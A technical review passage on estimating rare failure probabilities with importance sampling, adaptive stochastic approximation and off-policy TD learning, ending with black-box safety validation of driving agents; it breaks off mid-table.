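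At $N = 50$, cross-entropy ran for about 800 rounds and gave an estimate of $3.11 \times 10^{-52}$, roughly half the true value. The reported margin was 0.03%, but the estimate was off by more than 3,000 times that margin. A tester who didn't know the true value would have had good reason to trust the estimate.

The comparison does not show which approach is best, because Ahamed and colleagues left out the refinements de Boer and others had developed for large state spaces. They argue that those refinements rely on queues behaving similarly in many neighbouring states, which may not be true of other chains. They also left out Kollman's improvements to adaptive Monte Carlo.

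The last test of this kind used five queues, with some customers returning to earlier ones. Starting from the nominal law, ASA estimated the probability of reaching 10 customers as $6.14 \times 10^{-7}$ in about nine minutes. For 20 customers, the chain has 42,505 states. ASA's estimate was $7.79 \times 10^{-16}$ after two billion transitions, which took just under two hours. Neither batch method finished either case within ten hours. The result for 20 customers lies within the wider interval that de Boer had reported.

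### Why the mean time to failure is harder

Engineers often want to know how long a system will run before it fails. This is also an expected total, in which each step adds the time spent in the current state and only failure ends the run. ASA therefore applies unchanged, but the ideal law now makes failures rarer.

To see why, take a system that fails at each step with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays as it is. If each step takes one unit of time, the mean time to failure is $v = 1/\varepsilon$. The ideal law gives the failing step the probability

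$$q^*(\text{failure}) = \frac{\varepsilon \times (1 + 0)}{1/\varepsilon} = \varepsilon^2.$$

A run that took $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average now takes $1/\varepsilon^2$, because the ideal law favours runs with a large total reward, and here those are the long runs. If the reward is instead 1 for failing, the same principle steers the simulation towards failure.

Ahamed and colleagues measured the effect on the five queues with $N = 5$. An empty system took an average of 2,384 transitions to reach five customers under the nominal law, 28 under the proposal learned for the failure probability, and 13.6 million under the proposal learned for the mean time to failure. The last figure is of the same order as the square of the first. Learning is slower under this last proposal because the simulation seldom visits the states that matter most. The contraction is also weak, since $\alpha$ is close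 to 1 when nominal runs are long. The computing time rose from 9 minutes at $N = 5$ to 98 minutes at $N = 6$ and 15 hours at $N = 7$.

A standard identity avoids the problem. Let $T_N$ be the time an empty system takes to reach $N$ customers, and $T_0$ the time it takes to receive a customer and become empty again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[T_N] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T_0, T_N)]}{P(T_N < T_0)}.$$

The numerator is the average length of a cycle that stops early if it overflows, and plain simulation estimates it easily. The denominator is a failure probability, which ASA estimates well. For $N = 5$ the ratio is $0.5617/0.00567 = 99.07$, compared with 99.05 from the direct method. The ratio method took about 32 seconds instead of 548, but its margin was five times wider, so the time saved for equal accuracy is small at $N = 5$. The saving grows quickly with $N$ because the direct method takes about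 ten times longer for each extra customer.

### The limits of a table

With $N = 50$ the five-queue chain has about 3.2 million states. Ahamed and colleagues stopped there because the tables had become difficult to store on their computer, which had 512 megabytes of memory. A modern computer could hold these tables, but $N = 100$ gives 92 million states, and the simulation has to visit each relevant state many times. The run for $N = 20$ used about 47,000 transitions per state. With as many transitions per state, a run for $N = 50$ would have taken their machine more than five days.

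ASA also requires knowing the probability of every transition and being free to change any of them. Frank calls these assumptions difficult to achieve in practical applications. When the probabilities are known, value iteration can also solve the Bellman equation, without simulation, by repeatedly applying $F$ to the whole table. In the researchers' comparison, value iteration was better for high accuracy, while ASA was quicker at giving a rough estimate and compared more favorably as the number of states grew.

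Neither method works when the state includes continuous quantities such as positions and speeds, because a simulation may never visit exactly the same state twice. Ahamed and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a function approximator, which estimates a state's value from its features and so applies what it learns about one state to similar ones.

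## Replacing the table with a fitted function, 2008 onwards

The simplest function approximator is a linear model, which has far fewer adjustable numbers than the system has states. The tester describes each state by features $\phi_1(s), \dots, \phi_k(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest car, and sets

$$u(s) = \theta_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \theta_k\phi_k(s).$$

Learning changes only the coefficients $\theta_i$. In most problems no choice of coefficients reproduces the true value function $v$, so some error remains no matter how long learning continues.

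If the tester reports $u(s_0)$ as the failure probability, this error biases the result, and further simulation cannot remove the bias. If the tester uses $u$ only to steer the simulation and weights each new run by its full likelihood ratio, the error makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average.

### One poor fit used in two ways

Suppose the fitted function for the five-state machine is $u(x) = x/4$, where $x$ is the number of broken components. It is correct at both ends, 0 when everything works and 1 at failure, but it is a straight line, while the true value function rises steeply. Using $u$ directly as the estimate gives a failure probability of 0.25 from state 1, which is 205 times the true value of 1/820.

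Now put $x/4$ into the zero-variance formula in place of $v$. The resulting sampler steps up with probability 1 from state 1, 0.25 from state 2 and 0.182 from state 3. To find its variance, let $m(s)$ be the average squared estimate from a run that starts in $s$. The first step multiplies everything that follows by $p/q$, so

$$m(s) = \sum_{s'} q(s,s')\left(\frac{p(s,s')}{q(s,s')}\right)^{2}\bigl[r(s,s') + m(s')\bigr] = \sum_{s'} \frac{p(s,s')^2}{q(s,s')}\,\bigl[r(s,s') + m(s')\bigr],$$

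with $m = 0$ at terminal states. Frank (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, proves the corresponding recursion for discounted rewards. For the machine it gives

$$m(1) = 0.01\,m(2), \qquad m(2) = 0.04\,m(3) + 1.08\,m(1), \qquad m(3) = 0.055 + 0.99\,m(2).$$

The solution is $m(1) = 2.317 \times 10^{-5}$. Dividing by $(1/820)^2$ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of about 14.6 per run, compared with 819 for plain simulation. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 1,460 runs instead of 81,900. The average estimate is exactly 1/820.

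The saving in computing time is much smaller. This sampler never lets a run end safely, but it seldom pushes hard towards failure, so its runs average 45 steps, compared with 1.24 for plain runs. Per simulated step, the poor guide is only about one and a half times as efficient as plain simulation.

The error in the estimate is also skewed. The direct run 1-2-3-4 accounts for 82% of the failure probability, but the sampler produces it only once in 22 runs. A tester who simulates 15 runs has about an even chance of missing it. If the run is missing, the estimate averages about a fifth of the true value.

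Getting an unbiased estimate from a fitted function requires a separate final stage, in which the tester freezes the sampler and simulates new runs, multiplying the ratios $p/q$ over every step. The runs have to be new because the sampler depends on the ones used for learning. The weights have to cover the whole run because stopping early and adding the fitted value of the last state would reintroduce bias. A linear model can also give values of zero or below, so testers usually impose a small positive floor.

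### Changing only the rate of rare events

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, the conference paper that preceded Frank's thesis, drop ASA's requirement that the tester know and control every transition probability. In their setting a rare event, such as a gust of wind or a broken network link, happens in state $s$ with a known probability $\varepsilon(s)$, whatever the agent does. The tester can change this rate to $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ but cannot change, and need not know, what happens after a rare event or after a normal step. Those unknown probabilities cancel from the weight:

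$$w = \frac{\varepsilon(s)}{\hat\varepsilon(s)} \text{ after a rare event}, \qquad w = \frac{1-\varepsilon(s)}{1-\hat\varepsilon(s)} \text{ after a normal step}.$$

Their algorithm is called Rare Event Adaptive Stochastic Approximation (REASA). It estimates discounted rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma < 1$ per step. For every state it also tracks two contributions to the value. $T(s)$ is $\varepsilon(s)$ times the average of $r + \gamma V(s')$ after a rare event, and $U(s)$ is $1-\varepsilon(s)$ times the same average after a normal step. The tabular version works as follows:

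1. Start with any values $V(s)$ and set every sampling rate $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ to 1/2.
2. From the current state $s$, let the agent act and trigger a rare event with probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$.
3. Move $V(s)$ towards $w\,[r + \gamma V(s')]$. A running record of recent states passes part of the correction back to them.
4. Update $T(s)$ after a rare event and $U(s)$ after a normal step.
5. Set $\hat\varepsilon(s) = |T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|)$, but keep it between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ for some small $\delta$.

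A rare event that accounts for a quarter of a state's value therefore happens on a quarter of the visits to that state. The absolute values allow negative rewards, which ASA does not allow.

The first convergence result covers this tabular version. If the chain has a single set of states that it keeps returning to, $V$ converges to the true values with probability one, and each rate converges to $T/(T+U)$ wherever that value lies between the limits. Frank's proof reuses the proof for ASA, which doesn't require the proposal to approach the zero-variance law. REASA's proposal usually cannot approach it.

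The test of REASA used random chains with ten regular states and one rare-event state. Each regular state led to the rare one with probability 0.001, for a reward of about 10,000, while other steps earned about 1. Over 70 repetitions, the error curves of REASA and ASA were nearly indistinguishable, although ASA could alter every transition and REASA only one rate. Both outperformed ordinary TD learning, even though each TD "step" in the comparison contained 2,300 real transitions. However, rare events were easy to find in this problem, because every regular state was one step from the rare-event state and a starting rate of 1/2 produced rare events immediately.

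Frank and colleagues call $T/(T+U)$ the optimal rate, but it minimizes the variance only if little randomness remains after the choice between a rare event and a normal step. Suppose a gust has probability 0.001, and a robot falls with probability 0.01 after a gust and 0.00001 otherwise. Falls with and without a gust each contribute about $10^{-5}$ to the failure probability, so the rule sets the gust rate to 1/2. Falls without a gust then have weight 2, and the variance is no lower than in plain simulation. A gust rate of 3% would halve the number of runs needed for the same accuracy.

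### What goes wrong when a fit learns from altered data

The proposal affects where the values end up when they come from a fitted function, but not when they are stored in a table. The proof for ASA with a table relies on the Bellman averaging step $F$ being a contraction. Applying $F$ to a fitted function usually gives a function that the features cannot express, so learning in effect replaces it with the nearest one they can. The nearest function is the one with the smallest squared error, weighting each state by how often the simulation visits it. This projection can increase the distance used in the proof, which is the largest scaled error at any state, so the two steps together may not be a contraction.

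Even when learning converges, the result depends on which states the simulation visits. In this example, TD updates with correct one-step weights fit a straight line through zero, $u(x) = \theta x$, to the five-state machine. The table shows the slope that learning converges to for three ways of choosing states. The last column gives the relative variance per run if the tester freezes the fit and uses it as a guide. The table also includes the fixed guess $x/4$ for comparison.

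| States visited | Slope $\theta$, also the reported value of $v(1)$ | Error if reported | Relative variance as a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| As under the nominal law | 0.0032 | 2.7 times too high | 6.1 |
| As under the $x/4$ sampler | 0.024 | 20 times too high | 3.4 |
| All equally often | 0.05 | 41 times too high | 4.6 |
| No learning, $u = x/4$ | 0.25 | 205 times too high | 14.6 |

The sampler depends on the ratios between the fitted values of neighbouring states, not on the value at the starting state. The fit whose value at the starting state best estimates the failure probability is therefore not the best one for guiding the sampler.

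A worse problem is that the coefficients may grow without bound. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, give an example that goes back to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. Two states share one coefficient, with estimated values $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and the first leads to the second with no reward. If $\theta = 10$, an update moves the first state's value from 10 towards 20. With a step size of 0.1 and hardly any discounting, $\theta$ becomes 11, which raises the target to 22, and so on. Under the nominal law, the simulation also has to leave the second state, and the updates made there pull $\theta$ back down. An altered simulation may visit the second state too rarely for those updates to stop the growth.

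Importance sampling for failures can cause exactly this. Suppose a run starts in state C, where it fails with probability 0.001 and otherwise moves to state D, from which it always ends safely. The fitted values are $\theta$ for C and $2\theta$ for D. To see more failures, the tester raises the chance of failing from C to 0.9. With correct one-step weights, the average update at C is still proportional to $0.001 + 0.999 \times 2\theta - \theta$. The update at D is proportional to $-4\theta$, but it now occurs in only a tenth of the runs. Together they change $\theta$ by an average of

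$$a\,(0.001 + 0.598\,\theta)$$

per run, where $a$ is a small step size. Once $\theta$ is positive, it grows exponentially. Under the nominal law the average change is $a\,(0.001 - 2.998\,\theta)$, and $\theta$ settles at 0.00033.

Sutton and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out. The average update is stable if the simulation visits every state at least $\gamma$ times as often as the nominal law would enter it from the states visited. Data from the nominal law always meet this condition, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that linear TD converges on such data. In the example, the altered simulation visits D in 10% of runs, while the nominal law would enter it in 99.9%.

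Better features do not necessarily stop step-by-step updates from diverging. Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta (2001) point out in *Off-Policy Temporal Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that Baird's 1995 counterexample, which has seven states, uses linearly independent features that can represent the true values exactly. The coefficients still diverge. An exact fit does help the batch methods converge exponentially.

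### Weighting the whole run so far

Precup and colleagues multiply each update by the weight of the run up to that point, as well as by the one-step weight, which restores the nominal visit frequencies. In the example, a run that reaches D has weight $0.999/0.1 = 9.99$, which exactly offsets the rarity of such runs. They prove that their algorithm converges with probability one to a close approximation of the true values, but only for episodes of bounded length.

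The linear version of REASA uses the same correction. It assumes one rare-event rate $\varepsilon$ for the whole state space and learns one sampling rate $\hat\varepsilon$, treating all normal states as one large state and all rare-event states as another. It multiplies the features of each visited state by a running product $c$ of the weights. The second convergence result is that this version converges, with probability one, to the same coefficients as ordinary TD learning on unaltered data, so it keeps any bias ordinary TD would have. Frank's proof adapts that of Precup and colleagues, so it is safest to assume that it, too, covers only bounded episodes.

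Frank and colleagues warn that $c$ can cause high variance. They suggest no longer updating it if normal and rare-event states have separate features, but the proof uses the full product and does not cover this shortcut. The example with C and D shows the danger, because $\theta$ diverges with one-step weights alone even though only one rate differs from the nominal law and the failure state shares no feature with C or D. REASA would lower the failure rate as $\theta$ grew, which might stop the growth, but nobody has proved that it always does.

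The main test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The agent followed a fixed rule of keeping a tree of nine links and adding capacity to any link that was 90% full. A single broken link cut off part of the network and incurred a heavy penalty. The linear model had a constant and 270 binary features, six for each of the 45 possible links. These encoded whether the link existed, whether it had failed and which of four usage bands it was in.

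REASA raised the daily probability of a link failure from 0.00896 to 0.155. Its value estimate settled quickly, while ordinary TD was still fluctuating after 2,000 episodes of ten simulated years each, though TD reached the same value on longer runs. The original probability doesn't quite match the description of the network, in which each of the nine links fails once in 1,460 days. That would give 0.0062, while 0.00896 corresponds to one failure per link in 1,000 days.

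This experiment did not test whether TD was stable, because the researchers set the parameter $\lambda$ to 1. This parameter moves the target from the one-step value at 0 to the complete weighted outcome at 1. The complete outcome contains no fitted values, so errors in the fit cannot feed back through the target. When Frank later let the agent learn its own policy on the same task, REASA did no better than the standard algorithm, because the agent built networks with spare routes and broken links then hardly mattered.

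A run-length weight can have very high variance. Under the learned rate, a day without a failure has weight 1.17 and a day with one has weight 0.058. After 100 days the average of $c$ is still 1, but the average of $c^2$ is about 3.6 million, and in a typical run $c$ has shrunk to about $5 \times 10^{-14}$. By then the model learns almost nothing from such a run, and very rare runs with huge weights keep the average at 1. According to Sutton and colleagues, researchers eventually abandoned the approach of Precup and colleagues because of its very high variance.

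### Repairs that avoid or limit long products

Gradient TD methods need only one-step weights. *A Convergent O(n) Temporal-difference Algorithm for Off-policy Learning* introduced the first of them. The algorithm treats the average TD update as a vector and changes the coefficients in the direction that shortens it. In the example, the average update is $0.001 + 0.598\,\theta$. Ordinary TD adds this to $\theta$ and diverges, while gradient TD moves $\theta$ toward the value that makes it zero. The direction depends on the average update, which the algorithm estimates by learning a second set of coefficients with its own step size. Computation per step still grows only in proportion to the number of features.

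Two later versions, GTD2 and TDC, are now standard. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes both as stable on altered data and as converging to the fixed point of applying $F$ and then projecting. *Gaussian Approximation for Two-Timescale Linear Stochastic Approximation* (2025) extends results about algorithms with two learning speeds to both methods.

That fixed point is stable but can still be a poor answer. In the example it is $\theta = -0.0017$, a negative probability. Least-squares TD, which estimates the average update from data and solves for its zero directly, gives the same value given enough data. It has no step size to choose, but its computation per step grows with the square of the number of features. The network model's 271 coefficients would require a matrix of more than 73,000 entries. Cheng and Weare prove that least-squares TD estimates tiny probabilities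 efficiently, but only for tables. When a method first simplifies a continuous problem to a finite chain, their proof accounts for the error in estimating the chain but excludes the error from the simplification.

Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced, keeps a single set of coefficients and weights each update by how often a run would visit the state if the nominal law took over from the states the altered simulation visits. In the example, D gets a total emphasis of $0.1 + 0.999 = 1.099$ per run instead of 0.1. This weighting satisfies the stability condition for any proposal that can produce every nominal transition, and Yu later proved convergence with probability one.

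| Method in the C–D example | Average update | Where $\theta$ settles (true $v(C)$ is 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| TD on nominal data | $0.001 - 2.998\,\theta$ | 0.00033 |
| TD on altered data, one-step weights | $0.001 + 0.598\,\theta$ | grows without limit |
| TD with run-length weights | $0.001 - 2.998\,\theta$ | 0.00033 |
| Emphatic TD | $0.001 - 3.398\,\theta$ | 0.00029 |
| Gradient TD | moves $0.001 + 0.598\,\theta$ to 0 | $-0.0017$ |

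Emphatic TD computes the emphasis during the run by a recursion, $E_{n+1} = 1 + \gamma\, w_n E_n$, so discounting gradually reduces the influence of old weights. This limits the variance only if the discount is strong enough. In the network task, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and the learned failure rate, the average of $E$ settles at 20, but the average of $(\gamma w)^2$ is 1.05, so the variance grows by about 5% a day without limit. A failure probability has no discount, so discounting can't limit the variance when estimating one.

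None of the methods in the table gives an accurate value for C, because no multiple of these features can be 0.001 at C and 0 at D. The first fit is still an excellent guide for sampling. With $\theta = 0.00033$, 60% of the sampler's runs end in failure, and about 67 runs give a relative error of 10%, compared with about 100,000 for plain simulation.

A different approach is to ask when plain TD is safe without any repair. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, compare the ratio of forward to backward probability for each pair of neighbouring states in the nominal and altered chains. If these ratios differ by at most a factor of $c \ge 1$, ordinary TD converges whenever

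$$\gamma < \frac{2}{c+1}.$$

The altered chain must be reversible, meaning that in the long run it makes each transition as often as the reverse transition. The method visits states under the altered chain but draws the next state for each update from the nominal chain, so it needs no weights.

The theorem's condition is very restrictive for rare failures. Swapping breakages and repairs in a machine like the five-state one changes the ratio from 1/9 to 9, so $c = 81$ and the theorem requires $\gamma$ below 0.024. Without discounting, the theorem covers no change in the ratios. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TD may still converge when it isn't met.

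### A fitted function inside the weight

In most of these repairs the weight is exact and only the value function is approximate. Guin, Borkar and Bhatnagar (2025), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation*, study a problem in which the weight itself contains a fitted function. Their agent tries to minimize a risk-sensitive cost, the long-run growth rate of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\alpha \times \text{total cost}}]$, which penalizes rare, very expensive runs. The direction in which to improve the policy is an average under the law

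$$\tilde p(s,s') = p(s,s')\,\frac{e^{\alpha c(s,s')}\,V(s')}{\lambda V(s)},$$

where $c(s,s')$ is the cost of a step and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. This has the same form as the zero-variance law. The simulation follows $p$, so the fraction on the right is the importance weight, and the algorithm computes it from a linear fit of $V$.

Because ordinary TD could diverge here, Guin and colleagues use GTD2. They prove that each part of the algorithm converges for linear features if certain matrices are invertible and the features for $V$ are non-negative and orthogonal. Such features cannot overlap, so the model of $V$ in effect sorts states into groups and learns one number for each.

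The algorithm converges to a policy where an approximate gradient, computed with the fitted weight instead of the true one, is zero. More simulation does not correct this, because the fitted function affects the result as well as guiding the simulation. In grid worlds of up to 10,000 states, the algorithm still found policies with less variable costs than an earlier method that learned from complete trajectories. On the largest grid, it ran 100 million steps in about nine hours, while the earlier method took nearly fourteen. The experiments measured the cost of the learned policies but did not test the accuracy of a failure probability estimate.

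### From linear models to neural networks

A neural network learns its features along with its coefficients, so the average update is no longer a linear function of what it learns, and the stability arguments above do not carry over directly. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the known convergence results. For linear models, least-squares TD converges to the global solution even on altered data, and its error after $T$ steps shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. For one class of very large neural networks, ordinary TD converges to the global solution, but only on data from the nominal law. Gradient TD methods converge for nonlinear models on altered data, but according to the paper there is no known proof that they reach the global solution.

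A tester who reports a neural network's output as the failure probability therefore has no general guarantee that the estimate is accurate. The frozen sampler does not rely on these theorems, because its estimate is unbiased for any positive $u$, including a neural network, a Gaussian process or a linear model that has diverged. But the sampler may be very inefficient. If learning in the example stopped after $\theta$ had grown to 100, only about five in a million of the sampler's runs would end in failure, and the tester would need 200 times as many runs as with plain simulation.

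## Testing agents in simulators whose randomness is only partly controllable

ASA and most of the batch methods need the probability of every transition, which simulators for trained agents seldom provide. A driving simulator, for example, draws random numbers, runs the agent's neural network and the physics, and returns the next scene. Nobody can write down the probability of getting from one scene to another. But a tester can usually change some of the random inputs, such as the noise on a sensor or the acceleration of another car, and has a model of how often each value occurs.

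### The environment as a second player

Researchers treat these adjustable inputs as the moves of a second player. At each step, the player draws a disturbance $a$ from a known distribution $\pi(a \mid s)$, the nominal disturbance policy. Corso and colleagues (2022) call this model an adversarial MDP. The trained agent no longer makes decisions in it, because the agent's reactions are part of the transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. From here on, $a$ and $\pi$ refer to the disturbance, not to the agent's action. In one driving test they describe, the second player controlled a pedestrian's movements and the car's sensor noise, and earned a reward when the car hit the pedestrian.

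To make failures common, the tester replaces $\pi$ with a proposal $q(a \mid s)$. The weight of a run is then

$$w = \prod_{n=0}^{\tau-1} \frac{\pi(a_n \mid s_n)\,P(s_{n+1} \mid s_n,a_n)}{q(a_n \mid s_n)\,P(s_{n+1} \mid s_n,a_n)} = \prod_{n=0}^{\tau-1} \frac{\pi(a_n \mid s_n)}{q(a_n \mid s_n)}.$$

The unknown probabilities $P$ cancel, as they did in REASA, which is the special case where the only two disturbances are a rare event and a normal step.

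The tester still needs a trustworthy $\pi$, because the failure probability depends on it. In the pedestrian test, the disturbance probabilities came from expert knowledge. If they are wrong, even a perfect sampler estimates the failure probability under the wrong disturbance distribution.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

White-box methods use knowledge of how a system works. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* explains that they can give a high degree of confidence but do not scale to the large neural networks used in practice. *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning* (Schmerling, 2016) uses this kind of access to estimate a robot's chance of a collision near a planned path, with a confidence interval. Uesato and colleagues point out that this method needs an analytic model of the environment.

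Black-box methods test a system by running it, without formal guarantees. Corso's 2021 thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, looks for failures by sampling disturbances and assumes no knowledge of the system's design. "Black box" describes the agent, since the tester still knows and can change the distribution of disturbances. Xu and colleagues call a similar setting "grey-box" because they are describing the simulator. They know and can adjust how it draws disturbances, but not the rule that turns a disturbance into the next state.

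Estimation depends more on which random inputs the tester can change than on how the simulator is labeled. It also depends on where runs can start. Some algorithms need to be able to start the simulator in any state they choose, while the 2022 methods of Corso and colleagues work with simulators that always start from the beginning.

### When sampling in proportion to value gains nothing

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the probability of failure from state $s$ once disturbance $a$ has occurred. Among runs that fail, disturbance $a$ follows state $s$ with probability

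$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)}{v(s)}.$$

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proved that this is the zero-variance distribution if the disturbance determines the next state. The 2022 paper uses the formula under the same assumption, which Corso and colleagues say is common in safety testing but may not hold in general.

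When the next state is still random after the disturbance is chosen, the ideal sampling distribution changes the probabilities of the next states as well as those of the disturbances. The tester can't change the next-state probabilities, and changing only the disturbance probabilities may not improve the estimate at all.

Suppose a run has one step. An ordinary disturbance has probability 0.99 and leads to failure with probability 0.001. A rare one has probability 0.01 and leads to failure with probability 0.5. The failure probability is $0.00099 + 0.005 = 0.00599$, and the rare disturbance accounts for 83% of it. The formula therefore raises the chance of the rare disturbance from 1% to 83%, which makes 42% of runs fail.

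This sampler has the same variance as plain simulation, although it looks excellent. Failures after the ordinary disturbance now happen only once in about 6,000 runs, and each has weight $0.99/0.165 = 5.99$. Failures after the rare disturbance are about 2,500 times as common, but each has a weight of only 0.012.

The tie with plain simulation is not a coincidence. With a single step, the second moment of the weighted outcome is

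$$\sum_a q(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\right)^{2} Q(a) = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\,Q(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Substituting $q = \pi Q/v$ into this gives $v \sum_a \pi(a) = v$ when every disturbance can lead to failure, which is the same second moment as under plain simulation. With several steps, backward induction shows that this proposal is never worse than plain simulation if $Q$ is exact, but it may be no better.

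The cross-entropy method converges to this same distribution. It sets each disturbance's sampling probability to its frequency among weighted failures, and in the example 83% of those failures include the rare disturbance. More data would bring the method closer to a sampler that offers no gain in efficiency.

### The square-root rule

The best proposal minimizes the sum above. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

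$$\left(\sum_a \pi(a)\sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^{2} \le \sum_a q(a) \cdot \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2\,Q(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The first sum on the right is 1, so the left-hand side is a lower bound on the second moment. The second moment reaches this bound when $q(a)$ is proportional to $\pi(a)\sqrt{Q(a)}$. In the example, the products $\pi\sqrt{Q}$ are 0.0313 and 0.0071, which add up to 0.0384, so the smallest possible second moment is $0.0384^2 \approx 0.00147$.

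| Proposal | Chance of the rare disturbance | Runs that fail | Second moment | Runs for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, $\pi$ | 1% | 0.6% | 0.00599 | 16,600 |
| Proportional to $\pi Q$ | 83% | 42% | 0.00599 | 16,600 |
| Proportional to $\pi\sqrt{Q}$ | 18% | 9% | 0.00147 | 4,000 |

The best sampler produces less than a quarter as many failures as the value-proportional one, so the share of runs that fail is a poor measure of a sampler's quality. The same rule gives the 3% gust rate in the earlier robot example.

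The tester needs at least 4,000 runs here, however the disturbances are chosen, because the rest of the variance comes from randomness the tester can't control. If $Q$ is the same for every disturbance, the best proposal is the nominal one and importance sampling cannot help. According to the 2022 paper, Corso's thesis found that the variance falls as the disturbances gain influence over the next state. A tester can therefore reduce the variance by turning more of the simulator's random draws into disturbances, but the sampler then has more to learn.

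For runs of several steps, let $m(s)$ be the second moment of the weighted outcome from state $s$. Define the expected later second moment after disturbance $a$ as

$$M(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + m(s')\,\bigr].$$

The argument above, applied at each step, gives

$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{M(s,a)}, \qquad m(s) = \left(\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{M(s,a)}\right)^{2}.$$

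Since $M$ depends on the proposals used later in the run, the calculation works backwards from the last step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design* that this rule is optimal for runs of fixed length, including runs with rewards other than 0 and 1. If the disturbance determines the next state, $m(s')$ is $v(s')^2$ at every interior state, so $\sqrt{M}$ equals $Q$ and the rule gives the zero-variance law again.

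### Learning a low-variance policy

Computing $M$ exactly requires the unknown transition probabilities, so Liu and colleagues also derive a simpler rule, which chooses each step as if all later steps will follow the nominal law. For a failure probability, the outcome is 0 or 1 and therefore equals its square, so the second moment under the nominal law is $Q(s,a)$. The simpler rule is then $q \propto \pi\sqrt{Q}$ at every step. They prove that it never has a higher variance than nominal sampling if $Q$ is exact.

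Sampling in proportion to $\pi\sqrt{Q}$ can still be far from the best choice. In the five-state machine, the disturbance is a breakage or a repair, and it fixes the next state. Using $\pi\sqrt{Q}$ there gives a relative variance of 1.74 per run, so a relative error of 10% takes about 174 runs. Plain simulation needs 81,900 runs, while the value-proportional law needs one. Whether $\pi\sqrt{Q}$ or the value-proportional law is better depends on how much randomness remains after the disturbance.

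Work on choosing actions for low-variance evaluation began with ordinary rewards rather than rare failures. The tester there changes the agent's actions instead of the environment's, but the weights have the same form. Hanna, Thomas and colleagues (2017) showed in *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* that a zero-variance policy exists if all returns are positive and the environment is deterministic. When these conditions don't hold, their algorithm can still reduce the variance by gradient descent, and it needs no transition probabilities. After each batch of runs, it raises the probability of the actions in each run in proportion to the square of the run's weighted return.

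The method avoids the mistake that cross-entropy makes in the one-step example because it targets the variance directly. For a partly trained agent in a small grid world, 100 runs from the learned policy gave an 85% lower mean squared error than 100 nominal runs. The reduction was 31% for a fully trained agent, whose returns varied less. Another experiment varied how often the agent took an action with a very large reward, and the variance fell most when the action was rare.

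The method is still not ready for rare failures. When the only reward is 1 for failing, every safe run contributes an update of zero. If learning starts from the nominal law and one run in a million fails, the algorithm needs about a million runs before it learns anything. Hanna and colleagues also give an example in which no choice of actions can help, a version of the Mountain Car task where the environment occasionally multiplies the rewards by 1,000 whatever the agent does.

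Liu and colleagues learn from logged data instead, so the search for a good policy requires no new runs. For general rewards, they need the expected square of the future return, which they show satisfies a Bellman equation with the modified reward $2rQ - r^2$, where $r$ is the reward for the action and $Q$ is now the expected return. The algorithm fits $Q$ to the data, uses it to compute the modified rewards, and then uses those to fit a second function for the expected square.

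In a grid world with 27,000 states, this method needed 540 steps of new simulation to match the accuracy of 1,200 nominal steps, or 420 with twice as much logged data. The best earlier method needed 990. In a problem of matching customers to resources, the variance fell by 42% to 49%. These reductions are small compared with the factors of thousands that rare failures require, but the returns in these problems were not rare events.

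Moderate errors in the fitted function have little effect. A bound in the paper implies that if every fitted value is within 20% of the true one, the second moment at a single step rises by at most about 1%. That accuracy is much harder to achieve for rare failures, where a tiny absolute error can make a value wrong by a factor of 100.

### Dynamic programming for aircraft and cars

Some of the first samplers for this setting computed $v$ on a grid of states instead of learning it from runs. In 2010, Chryssanthacopoulos, Kochenderfer and Williams used dynamic programming, which solves the Bellman equation by working backwards from the end of a run, to improve estimates of the probability of conflicts between aircraft. In 2020, Corso and colleagues applied a similar idea to driving. Working backwards helps a lot when failures are rare, because the calculation starts from the collisions instead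 of having to find them by chance.

The car under test turns left across traffic at a junction without a protected signal. At each 0.18-second step, another driver can deviate from normal behaviour in one of six ways. Medium acceleration and medium braking each have probability 0.01. Strong acceleration, strong braking, switching the turn signal and changing the intention to turn each have probability 0.001. The researchers had no road data for these probabilities and chose them to make larger disturbances rarer.

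They divided each car's position and speed into 15 values each. With two lanes and a turn signal, this gives 900 states per car and 810,000 for a pair of cars, which a computer can handle. Five cars would have about $6 \times 10^{14}$ joint states, so the researchers solved four separate problems, each with the tested car and one other, and trained a neural network to combine the results. The network averages the four failure probabilities and an estimate of its own, using weights that depend on the scene. It learns from weighted runs of the full simulation, using its current estimate to choose the disturbances, as adaptive Monte Carlo does.

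Four drivers with seven options each have 2,401 possible combinations per step. The researchers reduced this to 28 by letting only one driver act at a time. This rules out any collision that requires two drivers to deviate at the same moment.

| Sampler | Two cars: runs with a collision | Two cars: average log-likelihood | Five cars: runs with a collision | Five cars: average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
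| Nominal | 0.8% | −0.31 | 0.11% | −0.44 |
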